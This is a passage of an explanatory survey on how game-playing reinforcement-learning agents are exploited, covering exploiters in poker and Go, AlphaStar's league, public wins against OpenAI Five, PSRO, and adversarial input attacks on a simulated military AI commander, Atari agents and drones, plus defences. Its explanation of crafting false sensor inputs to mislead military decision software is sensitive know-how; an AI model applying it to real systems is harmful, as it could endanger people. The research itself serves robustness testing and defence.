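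A learned exploiter provides information that an exploitability score alone does not. In Leduc poker, a policy from seven passes of a faster version of CFR has an exploitability of 1.01, almost the same as the score of 1 for always folding. The exploiter took much longer to learn to beat the CFR policy, which shows that the CFR policy's mistakes are harder to find.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two variants of an AlphaZero replica at Go, each searching 800 positions per move. The exploiter won about 40% of its games against the stronger variant and 20% against the weaker one, so the variant that was better in ordinary play was easier to exploit. A curriculum of gradually increasing search, like the one used against KataGo, raised the exploiter's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues instead read the published results as 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one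 searching 800 positions. The 65% figure is the safer estimate for the searching victim, which they judge to be at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman.

### Removing the player's options

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can only play the game. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that can remove one of the victim's legal actions, such as raising, before the victim chooses. In a real system, this might correspond to a disabled actuator or a software service that stops responding. An equilibrium calculated for the full game offers no guarantee here, because removing actions changes the game.

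Kujur trained a network to choose which of the victim's actions to remove in each situation, while the victim kept learning under these restrictions. The victim used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action. The games were versions of Leduc poker with more and more card ranks. The table shows the victim's average result per hand.

| Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned result ÷ random result |
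|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur takes the rise in the ratio from 2.2 to 4.8 as a sign that the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the game. But most of the rise comes from random removal doing less harm in the larger games. If random removal had stayed at −1.17, the last ratio would be 2.6. The ratios also include what the victim was losing before the attack. Without that loss, they are about 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, so they jump after the smallest game and then show no clear trend.

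It matters where an attacker removes the victim's actions. In standard Leduc poker, with a simpler learning victim, Kujur compared learned removal with random removal in the same number of situations. The victim lost 2.32 per hand with learned removal and 1.03 with random removal. An attacker that could not see the victim's private card still caused a loss of 1.71. Training a victim with randomly missing actions helped only a little.

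Some of this damage would happen to any player, since even a perfect poker player loses money if it cannot fold a bad hand. These losses therefore do not measure exploitability in the usual sense. Much of the loss also depends on the opponent having time to adapt. Removing actions cost the simpler victim 0.58 per hand when it was done only after training, but 2.65 when both sides kept learning under the restrictions.

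### The price of punishing weak play

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it wins less than it could from weak opponents. Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem to win more by adapting to its opponent. It extends an earlier program, AlphaHoldem, with a network that processes the session's previous hands. During training it plays against strong and weak earlier versions of itself, as well as simple scripted opponents such as a "maniac", who nearly always raises, and a "nit", who plays only strong cards.

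In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the hand-written opponents it had trained on and 1.16 against hand-written opponents that were new to it. An equilibrium policy won about 0.41 and 0.53 against the same two groups. When the researchers hid the previous hands from AlphaExploitem, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its original winnings came from adapting to the opponent.

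To check that this did not make the program weak, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium policy, and in Leduc poker it came close to breaking even. That is a poor test of safety because exploitable players can pass it. In their Kuhn poker results, the maniac and the nit both break even against the equilibrium policy, but each loses a quarter of a chip per hand to a best response. AlphaExploitem could also break even against an equilibrium player and lose to an opponent who had studied it. The researchers did not train an exploiter against it.

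Adapting to an opponent probably makes AlphaExploitem easier to exploit, because a policy that punishes one opponent can be easy for another to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always throwing paper beats a player who keeps throwing rock but loses once that player switches to scissors. A poker opponent could similarly bet and raise recklessly for a while, let AlphaExploitem adjust, and then change style. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sandholm said Libratus did not try to learn its opponents' mistakes because doing so leaves a program open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy. Nearly all of AlphaExploitem's test opponents kept to one style throughout, so the size of this risk is unknown. It probably depends on how far and how quickly the program moves away from equilibrium.

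### Equilibrium methods beyond poker

Many poker methods depend on listing everything the opponent might hold. This is easy with 1,326 hands, but not in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges an army and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of game states in Stratego at about 10^535.

DeepNash, a 2022 program, learned Stratego without such a list and without searching ahead during play. It trains by self-play, with a reward that penalises each player for moving too far from a reference policy. This penalty keeps the two players' policies from cycling, so they converge. The resulting policies become the new reference, and in small games, repeating this process approaches an equilibrium. DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and won nearly every match against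 other programs. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer says he would expect it to do very well at the World Championship. However, its Gravon ranking reflects how well it does against the usual players there and doesn't measure its exploitability.

Equilibrium methods have not replaced simpler self-play in most other games, partly because they are awkward to combine with the usual ways of training large networks. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, note that methods with convergence guarantees have relied on counterfactual values like those in CFR, which do not fit policy-gradient methods such as PPO. They proved the first such guarantee for a policy-gradient method, but it ensures only that some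 policy during training will come close to the equilibrium of a slightly modified game.

The specialised methods also showed no clear advantage over well-tuned self-play in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, which included CFR-based methods. Developers who mainly want a program that wins can train one without much computing power. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent plays Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won more than a quarter of their games against it, without the millions of practice games that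 a trained exploiter would have.

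## Training against many opponents in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and fighting games

Plain self-play produced a program that beat the best human players of Generals.io, but an agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so new learning can overwrite a skill that the agent no longer practises. For example, an agent might defend against air attacks so well that its opponent stops using them. After enough games against ground armies, the agent may forget that defence, and air attacks will work again.

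Training against a population of opponents should prevent this. The agent continues to play older opponents, so it has to keep beating them, and other agents can train specifically to find its weaknesses. DeepMind used both ideas in AlphaStar, which in 2019 became the first program to reach the top league of human players in the video game StarCraft II.

### How much self-play forgets

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Players see enemy units only near their own, so they often have to commit to a plan before they know their opponent's. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of choosing an agent's training opponents. The tests used one map and one of the game's three races, each of which has its own units and buildings.

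| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column is an average over the course of training. Self-play produced a strong agent, but on average it lost more often than it won against whichever earlier version was hardest for it to beat. Choosing opponents equally from past versions, as fictitious play does, reduced the forgetting but left the agent much weaker. Vinyals and colleagues explain that such an agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time.

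### Choosing opponents by how often they win

AlphaStar's remedy for the wasted games is prioritised fictitious self-play. An agent $A$ meets a frozen opponent $B$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that often beat the agent. A larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. An alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, which helps when the hardest ones are too strong to learn from. The table shows how an agent would divide its games among four opponents.

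| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share with $1-x$ | Share with $(1-x)^2$ | Share with $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 80% | 12% | 4% | 29% |
| 50% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 55% | 73% | 16% |

The rule matters most when a single opponent has found an exploit. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against 899 opponents but 5% against one other, the exploiter. Its average win rate is still 94.9%, and if it chose opponents with equal probability, it would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games. Under the rule, the exploiter's share of games rises to about 2% with $p=1$ and 29% with $p=2$, so the agent gets enough practice to learn a defence.

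### Main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once and regularly stored frozen copies as further opponents. By the end it had created almost 900 players. All the agents started from networks trained to imitate human games.

Three of the agents, one for each race, were main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to play well. A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league, chosen by the prioritised rule. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that it could no longer beat.

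Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. If a main exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it spent half its time playing earlier versions of the main agents near its own level. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the human-imitation network, so it had to search for a weakness again.

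The other six were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They faced frozen players from the whole league, again with a preference for the hardest. When a league exploiter beat every player more than 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps, the league stored a copy of it and then reset the exploiter with a probability of 25%.

An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The exploiters therefore gave AlphaStar the kind of opponent that KataGo's self-play lacked. AlphaStar's use of several exploiters and repeated resets should also make it harder for one style of attack to dominate training, as rings did in KataGo's iterated adversarial training.

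Each reset also returned an exploiter to imitating people, and the training penalised all agents for straying too far from human play. This makes sense for a program that will face people, but probably made it harder to find a strategy as strange as the one that beat KataGo.

### What the exploiters contributed

In the same simplified setting, Vinyals and colleagues first trained a league of main agents only, which reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, this gain of 284 points means winning about two-thirds of games against the original agents. Human data made a larger difference, since an agent trained without any was rated 149.

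The gain may partly reflect the choice of test opponents, which included 40 exploiters from the full-scale league and agents trained to follow particular human strategies. An agent that has practised against exploiters has an advantage in such a test, even if it would do no better against an entirely different attack.

A second measure compared whole leagues, with each playing its best mixture of agents. The scores were 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues treat this as a measure of exploitability, but a league's own exploiters also count towards its score. DeepMind deployed only the main agents, so the score is a weaker guide to how easily an opponent could exploit them.

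In the full-scale league, the main exploiters became less successful over time and the main agents improved against strategies kept out of training, which suggests that the main agents became more robust. The main agents then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's online service, and ranked above 99.8% of human players. Anonymity kept opponents from preparing for AlphaStar or deliberately playing it again, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of games when that anonymity was lost. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the games did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

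### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI ran that kind of test with OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2. Two teams of five players control powerful characters called heroes and try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base along three lanes. OpenAI Five had no exploiters. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

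On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of its 117 heroes. The OG player N0tail said he was sure his team could win at least one game out of five, and he expected them to win more often as they kept playing (Irpan, 2019).

OpenAI's earlier bot for one-on-one games had beaten professionals, but when visitors to a tournament played it more than 1,000 times, some found ways to win. *More on Dota 2* describes one trick, in which players lured newly created creeps into chasing them until dozens were following. OpenAI (2019) did not know how vulnerable its five-player system was to similar tricks, and invited the public to find out.

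From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of them and lost 42 games to 29 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the main game began. Without those games, its win rate is still about 99.0%.

The bots' losses were concentrated among a few teams. It took 459 games for anyone to win, but one team eventually won ten in a row. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so a team could keep using any strategy that worked.

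The team with ten straight wins avoided large fights and attacked along separate lanes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Its players killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached the team's base. Some buildings are much harder to damage without creeps, so OpenAI Five struggled to break in. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, and bought items that damage buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient once the path to it was open.

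According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found an exploit as easy to carry out as those that work on hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, because the 115 players who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put the top 5% of players at around 5,000. They were experts, unlike the weak program that beat KataGo, so some of their success came from skill.

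Even so, the 99.4% win rate came mostly against teams without a working plan, and the public had just four days to find one. Brockman also told players that OpenAI Five's scripted parts, such as the order in which heroes buy items, were a weakness that training would not change, but he thought the system could learn to handle invisibility. Nobody trained a program specifically to exploit OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues did use about a fifth of the computation to train a new version, which won over 98% of its games against the old one, but it may simply have been a better player.

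### The general scheme

AlphaStar's league is one form of a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and others introduced in 2017. PSRO starts with a few policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy against every other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only move is to choose a policy, and calculate its equilibrium. The result is a mixture that uses policy $\pi_j$ with probability $\sigma_j$.
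3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

If there are $k$ policies and $v(\pi,\pi_j)$ is what $\pi$ earns against $\pi_j$, the new policy is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\, v(\pi, \pi_j)$$

Other training methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights $\sigma_j$. Self-play puts all the weight on the latest policy, and fictitious play spreads it equally over all policies so far. AlphaStar's league gives each kind of agent its own weights, based on win rates.

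In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the population. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between these two is to play paper every time. The best response to that is scissors. Self-play would then go back to rock, but PSRO keeps all three policies in the population. Their equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against it.

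The equilibrium of a payoff table protects only against the policies in the table and mixtures of them. In the second round, when the population contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses to scissors every time. In a small game, PSRO can keep adding exact best responses until none is missing. In StarCraft II, where an agent has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, training finds only approximate best responses, and nobody can list all the missing policies.

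Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tested PSRO in six simple two-player video games by freezing the trained policies and training an exploiter against them. PSRO was harder to exploit than self-play in four games but easier to exploit in Pong and a basketball game. In a boxing game, one self-play agent learned to hide in a corner. This worked against opponents that never learned to find it, but an exploiter soon learned to find it and scored heavily.

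A method called Nash-DQN did better than PSRO in five of the six games. It estimates the value of every pair of actions and calculates an equilibrium from those estimates at each step. This is practical when each player has only a few buttons to press, but not when there are $10^{26}$ choices.

### Exploiters in Street Fighter

In experiments first published in 2024, Ding and colleagues ran a harder test with the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the same character, Ryu, and the agents saw the game as screen images. Each method trained separate agents for the left and right sides. The researchers then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it with PPO until the exploiter stopped improving.

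| Training method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | Best Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | Not reported | Not reported | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
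| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league used about 14 times as many training steps as the two agents learning against each other, and its agents had much higher ratings, but exploiters beat both groups about equally often. Ding concludes that methods such as PSRO and the league can make policies more robust, because the agents trained only against the built-in opponent lost 99% of the time. The improvement is small in practice, since an exploiter that wins 94% of its games has clearly found a weakness.

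The agents blocked some attacks, but human testers could beat them fairly consistently without a trained exploiter. The testers stayed on the defensive and kicked low at the right moment.

These agents were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in fighter was rated higher than most of them. A league as large as AlphaStar's might do better. The win rates come from the end of the exploiters' training and do not show how long each exploiter took to succeed, so the league may have made its agents' weaknesses harder to find without removing them. Still, the experiment shows that Elo can rise a lot while exploitability barely falls.

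### Searching for situations instead of opponents

An exploiter reveals weaknesses only in situations it learns to reach. MADRID searches the situations directly, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* contrasts it with the attack on KataGo. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues used MADRID on TiZero, a strong agent for a simulated football game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 zones and groups situations by the zone the ball is in. For each zone, it stores one situation for each of several reference policies. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much better the reference policy would have done from the same start. The new situation replaces the one stored for its zone and reference policy if its regret is higher.

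The search keeps the worst case from every zone, so it finds varied failures instead of many versions of one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* illustrates mistakes over the offside rule, among other failures. A reference policy doesn't have to be better at football than TiZero overall, since it only needs to do better from one starting position. This makes the method useful for finding skills that an agent lacks or has forgotten.

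To exploit one of TiZero's mistakes, an opponent would still have to create the right situation during a game, as in the attack on KataGo. Developers can use these situations more easily than attackers because they can start training games from them.

### The price of a population

AlphaStar's twelve agents each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so about three-quarters of this computation went into training opponents that DeepMind never meant to deploy. Few groups can afford this much computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) followed AlphaStar's design with one main agent and four exploiters, but could generate game data only 1/73 as fast and learn from it 1/30 as fast. Leagues have nevertheless spread to other fields, and one was used to train the AI pilot that won a simulated air-combat contest in 2020.

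League training is easiest to justify when developers expect opponents like those in the league. Main agents keep practising against old strategies and known exploits, and a developer who learns of a new attack can add it to the population. But the league can correct only weaknesses that its exploiters find in the time they have. At AlphaStar's training speed, the 4 billion steps allowed to a main exploiter before a reset were a few percent of a main agent's training. That share would have been enough for the first attacks on simulated robots, but the cyclic attack on KataGo took about 14% of its victim's training compute. An attacker outside the league can also keep practising against the finished agent without a time limit.

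## False inputs to an AI commander in a simulated battle

AlphaStar's opponents could beat it only by playing StarCraft II. In a war, an enemy might also falsify an AI commander's information, causing a program that would win with accurate reports to send its forces to the wrong place. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) tested this on agents that direct an armoured force in a modified version of StarCraft II. Small changes to the inputs made the well-trained agents fight much worse.

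### The battle and its commander

Command and control is the military term for directing forces based on reports about the battlefield. A commander's staff has time to test only a few plans against a few possible enemy plans, and US Army researchers hope that software could propose and test many more. Such software needs millions of steps of practice, so the simulator must run faster than real time. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes how researchers adapted StarCraft II for this purpose by replacing its icons with military symbols and scaling the units' speed, range and damage to resemble those of real vehicles.

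Dabholkar and colleagues used two scenarios. In both, the agent commands a blue force against a red force that follows a fixed script. In TigerClaw, which Army experts designed, blue has tanks, infantry vehicles, mortars, scouts and aircraft, and must cross a dry riverbed and defeat red on the other side. In NTC, blue defends Fort Irwin, the site of the Army's National Training Center.

The agent receives a 256-by-256-pixel map image, which shows the terrain and both sides' units, and a list of 287 numbers that encode information such as unit types and health. It gives orders to five groups of units in turn. Each group can do nothing or move to one of nine areas of the map, attacking any enemy within range on the way. The agent gains 10 points for each red unit destroyed and loses 10 for each blue one. In TigerClaw, it also gains 10 for each unit that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for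 each that retreats.

The researchers trained some agents for about 40 million time steps with PPO, the method used to train the first robot attackers. They trained others for about 100 million steps with A3C, an older method in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel. All the agents trained on true information.

### How small changes add up

The attacker intercepts the agent's input at each time step, changes it slightly and passes it on. This doesn't alter the battle itself, so the agent bases its orders on false information and its units carry them out in the actual situation.

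To calculate the change, Dabholkar and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which came from research on fooling image classifiers. If $x$ is the true input and $f(x)$ is the network's output, the false input is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the output is from a target $y$. With images, $y$ is the correct label. Nobody knows the correct order in a battle, so $y is the order the network rates highest, which assumes that a trained agent usually chooses well. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each input number would increase or reduce the loss. The attack moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, which makes the network less likely to choose that order.

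Suppose a network has only four inputs. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and orders an attack in the centre if the sum is positive and on the left if it is negative. The table shows the attack on this network with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Weight | True input | False input | True contribution | False contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
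| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −1.20 | −1.30 |
| Sum | | | 0.30 | −0.10 |

No input has changed by more than 0.05, but the order switches from centre to left. In general, the sum moves by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights, so an attacker can usually move it further when there are more inputs. The commander's map has 65,536 pixels. If each had a weight of 0.001, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction would move the sum by 0.66. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving it by about 0.003. Real networks are not simple sums, but they often behave like them over a large enough range for the method to work.

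### What the false inputs did

Dabholkar and colleagues ran 100 battles at each attack strength. They measured the damage by score, casualties and partial wins (battles that blue ended in better health than red), but did not report rates of outright victory. In most cases the median score fell steeply at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or 0.08, although results there varied widely from battle to battle. Stronger attacks were more reliable, but each increase in strength added less damage. The researchers judged 0.1 to be the best compromise between causing damage and avoiding detection.

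Without interference, the PPO agent in TigerClaw destroyed most of the red force within 100 time steps. With false inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it often sent its units to areas with no enemies. Its aircraft, which were crucial to winning, ended with 2% of their health, while red's aircraft kept 77%. In NTC, the agent normally pursued the attackers, but false inputs made it retreat to the bottom of the map. Blue's casualties rose only slightly because its units avoided the fighting, but red survived in much better health. Partial wins dropped sharply in both scenarios.

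For most of the agents, changing the map image alone did about as much harm as changing both inputs, while small changes to the list of 287 numbers did little. The map has far more numbers to change. The result also shows that these agents did not use the true information in the list to correct a false map.

The A3C agent in TigerClaw seemed to resist the attack. It lost relatively few points even when the attack was strong, but it had scored much lower than the PPO agent to begin with. To separate the effect of the training method from that of skill, the researchers trained a PPO agent for only 1 million steps, until it played about as badly. It also resisted the attack. Both weak agents kept giving nearly the same orders when their inputs changed, so false inputs had little effect on them. A3C kept a slightly larger share of its ordinary score than PPO under weak attacks and a smaller share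 under strong ones, so the researchers drew no conclusion about which method is more robust.

### Atari games and the problem of speed

The attack on the simulated commander follows *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which first showed that such changes could defeat a trained game-playing agent. The agents tested had been trained by three different methods to play four Atari games from the screen image. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase a change this small. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the system after it had processed the image.

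These attacks used the network's weights, but Huang and colleagues also tried attacks without them. They trained a substitute agent on the same game, calculated the input changes that would mislead it, and used those changes on the victim. The substitute-based attacks were weaker but still did substantial damage in most games, even when the two agents had learned by different methods. An enemy who tried this against a military system would need a good copy of the simulator the system was trained in.

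Another obstacle is time, since an Atari game running at 60 frames a second leaves an attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), Tekgul, Wang and colleagues found that the gradient sign method needs only one or two milliseconds. But their agents base each decision on the last four frames, and by the time the attacker has seen all four, the agent has already stored the earlier ones, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory to change them.

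Tekgul and colleagues' solution is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that pushes the network towards bad actions almost whatever is on the screen. For Pong, calculating one from a recorded game took about 5 to 138 seconds, depending on the version and the agent, and adding it during play took 0.027 milliseconds. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, such patterns ruined the performance of nearly every agent they tested on three Atari games, while random noise of the same strength did little harm. The attacker still needs the victim's weights to calculate the pattern. A commander that issues orders every few seconds would leave plenty of time for the ordinary method, so access to the weights is likely to be a greater obstacle than speed.

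### Who could alter the commander's picture?

Dabholkar and colleagues imagine a cyberattack in which hacked sensors send corrupted data. The attacker would need access to the data feed and a copy of the network's weights. Someone with that much control might not bother with subtle changes. As Tekgul and colleagues point out, an attacker who can rewrite an agent's memory can destroy its performance without calculating any perturbation. A hacker who controls the whole map could likewise delete the enemy's tanks from it. Subtle changes are useful mainly if a person or another program is checking the data.

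An enemy can also create false inputs without hacking anything. A decoy adds a unit that doesn't exist, jamming removes reports, and a fake satellite-navigation signal shifts a vehicle's reported position. These acts change a few inputs a lot, whereas the attack on the simulated commander changes every pixel a little. Huang and colleagues tested an attack more like these acts, which limits the total change to the image but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. In Pong, this attack drew a fake ball below the real one, which the agent then missed. For the same total change, concentrated attacks did the most damage, and in most cases they worked almost as well when the attacker had trained its substitute by a different method.

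However, a good decoy would also fool a human. If every report shows a tank battalion on the left, a sensible commander may send forces there, and losing as a result doesn't mean the commander's judgement was flawed. Imperceptible changes to the map are a better test of the network's own weaknesses, because a person wouldn't notice them.

*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for a realistic attack. First, the false observation must be one that could occur in the game. Second, it should differ from the truth only in a few inputs that a faulty sensor might plausibly get wrong. Third, changes that would seriously mislead an expert should be rare. Noise spread over an entire map fails the second condition and probably the first.

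The researchers, from the US research organisation MITRE, applied these conditions to CyberStrike, a game in which an agent directs four hackers against a network whose connections are hidden at first. They changed one input at one time step, then played out the rest of the game. For one agent, the most damaging input to change was the one that showed whether a particular node defended another. If a false value hides that connection, the agent may attack the defended node and lose a hacker to the counterattack.

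Timing also mattered, since falsifying the same input tended to help the agent in the first two steps but hurt it most around steps 10 and 15. A false report can change an order without making it worse, particularly if the agent's original choice was poor. When Bissey and colleagues tried attacks designed for one agent on four others, success depended mostly on which agent was attacked.

False reports can also come from a commander's own side. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked the messages that cooperating agents send each other. In almost all of their tests, altering carefully chosen messages did at least as much harm as altering random ones.

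An enemy who can act only through moves on the battlefield doesn't need access to the data feed, but must learn how the commander reacts. Dabholkar and colleagues did not test such an enemy, because red's script never changed. Their agents may well be vulnerable to one, since they had trained against a single scripted opponent, like the Street Fighter agents that lost almost every game to exploiters. A real enemy could also combine the two approaches, using false inputs to send blue's tanks to an empty valley and then attacking the position they had left. The measured losses might therefore understate what a capable enemy could do with the same false inputs.

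It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to more realistic wargames. StarCraft II resembles wargames in many respects, but Goodman and colleagues judged simple Atari-style games to be closer in the variety of scenarios and winning conditions. Learning agents for wargames are also still immature. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a system with separate levels of command did not improve performance in its first tests on a simplified combat simulation.

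### Defences and their cost

Dabholkar and colleagues recommended adversarial training and detecting false inputs, but tested neither. No later study seems to have tested defences on the same simulated commander, so the best evidence about defences comes from tests on other agents.

Tekgul and colleagues compared two earlier defences on Atari agents. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from previous frames and actions. If the network's output for the real frame is very different from its output for the predicted one, the agent acts on the prediction instead. SA-MDP trains the network to respond similarly to similar inputs. The table shows each agent's average score without an attack and under whichever of five attacks lowered it most.

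| Game | Defence | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | None | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | Visual Foresight | 21 | −21 | −20.5 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-MDP | 21 | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Freeway | None | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | Visual Foresight | 32 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-MDP | 30 | 30 | 29.4 | 20.9 |

Neither defence lowered the agent's score without an attack in Pong, where 21 is a perfect score. In Freeway, Visual Foresight lowered that score by 6% and SA-MDP by 12%. SA-MDP protected the Pong agent completely at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and not at all at 0.02, so a defender who underestimates the attacker even slightly may get no benefit. Visual Foresight worked well against some attacks, but in each game at least one attack defeated it at the higher strengths.

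Adversarial training, which adds false inputs to the agent's practice, can make learning unstable and lower ordinary performance while still failing against strong attacks, according to research that Tekgul and colleagues cite. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the method takes a lot of computation and generalizes poorly.

Tekgul and colleagues also built a detector that looks for unusual sequences of actions, and report that it caught every known type of perturbation. A detector like this could work for the simulated commander, because its orders changed noticeably under attack. But the detector can't recover the true situation, so somebody else would have to take over after an alarm. Attackers have also defeated similar detectors for images by designing their changes to evade them.

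The most encouraging result comes from small delivery drones. In Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, simulated drones adjust their speed to keep apart, using positions that each one broadcasts. At each step, an attacker may falsify everything a drone observes, including positions by up to 60 metres and speeds by up to 2 metres per second. If $S$ is the true observation, $V(S)$ is the network's estimate of future reward and $\kappa$ is the list of limits, the false observation is

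$$S' = S - \kappa \odot \text{sign}(\nabla V(S))$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists number by number. This is the gradient sign method with a separate, physically meaningful limit for each input.

Zongo and colleagues trained a policy on a mixture of true and false observations, rewarding it for acting the same way on both and for staying close to a policy that already worked well on true ones. The ordinary policy avoided nearly all dangerous approaches (those within 100 metres) until the attacker was falsifying about 25% of observations, and the defended policy did so until about 35%. At 95%, the ordinary policy had about 18 dangerous approaches per simulated episode and the defended one about 5. With true observations, the two were about equally safe. Both parts of the training were necessary, because rewarding consistency alone made the drones unsafe even without an attack.

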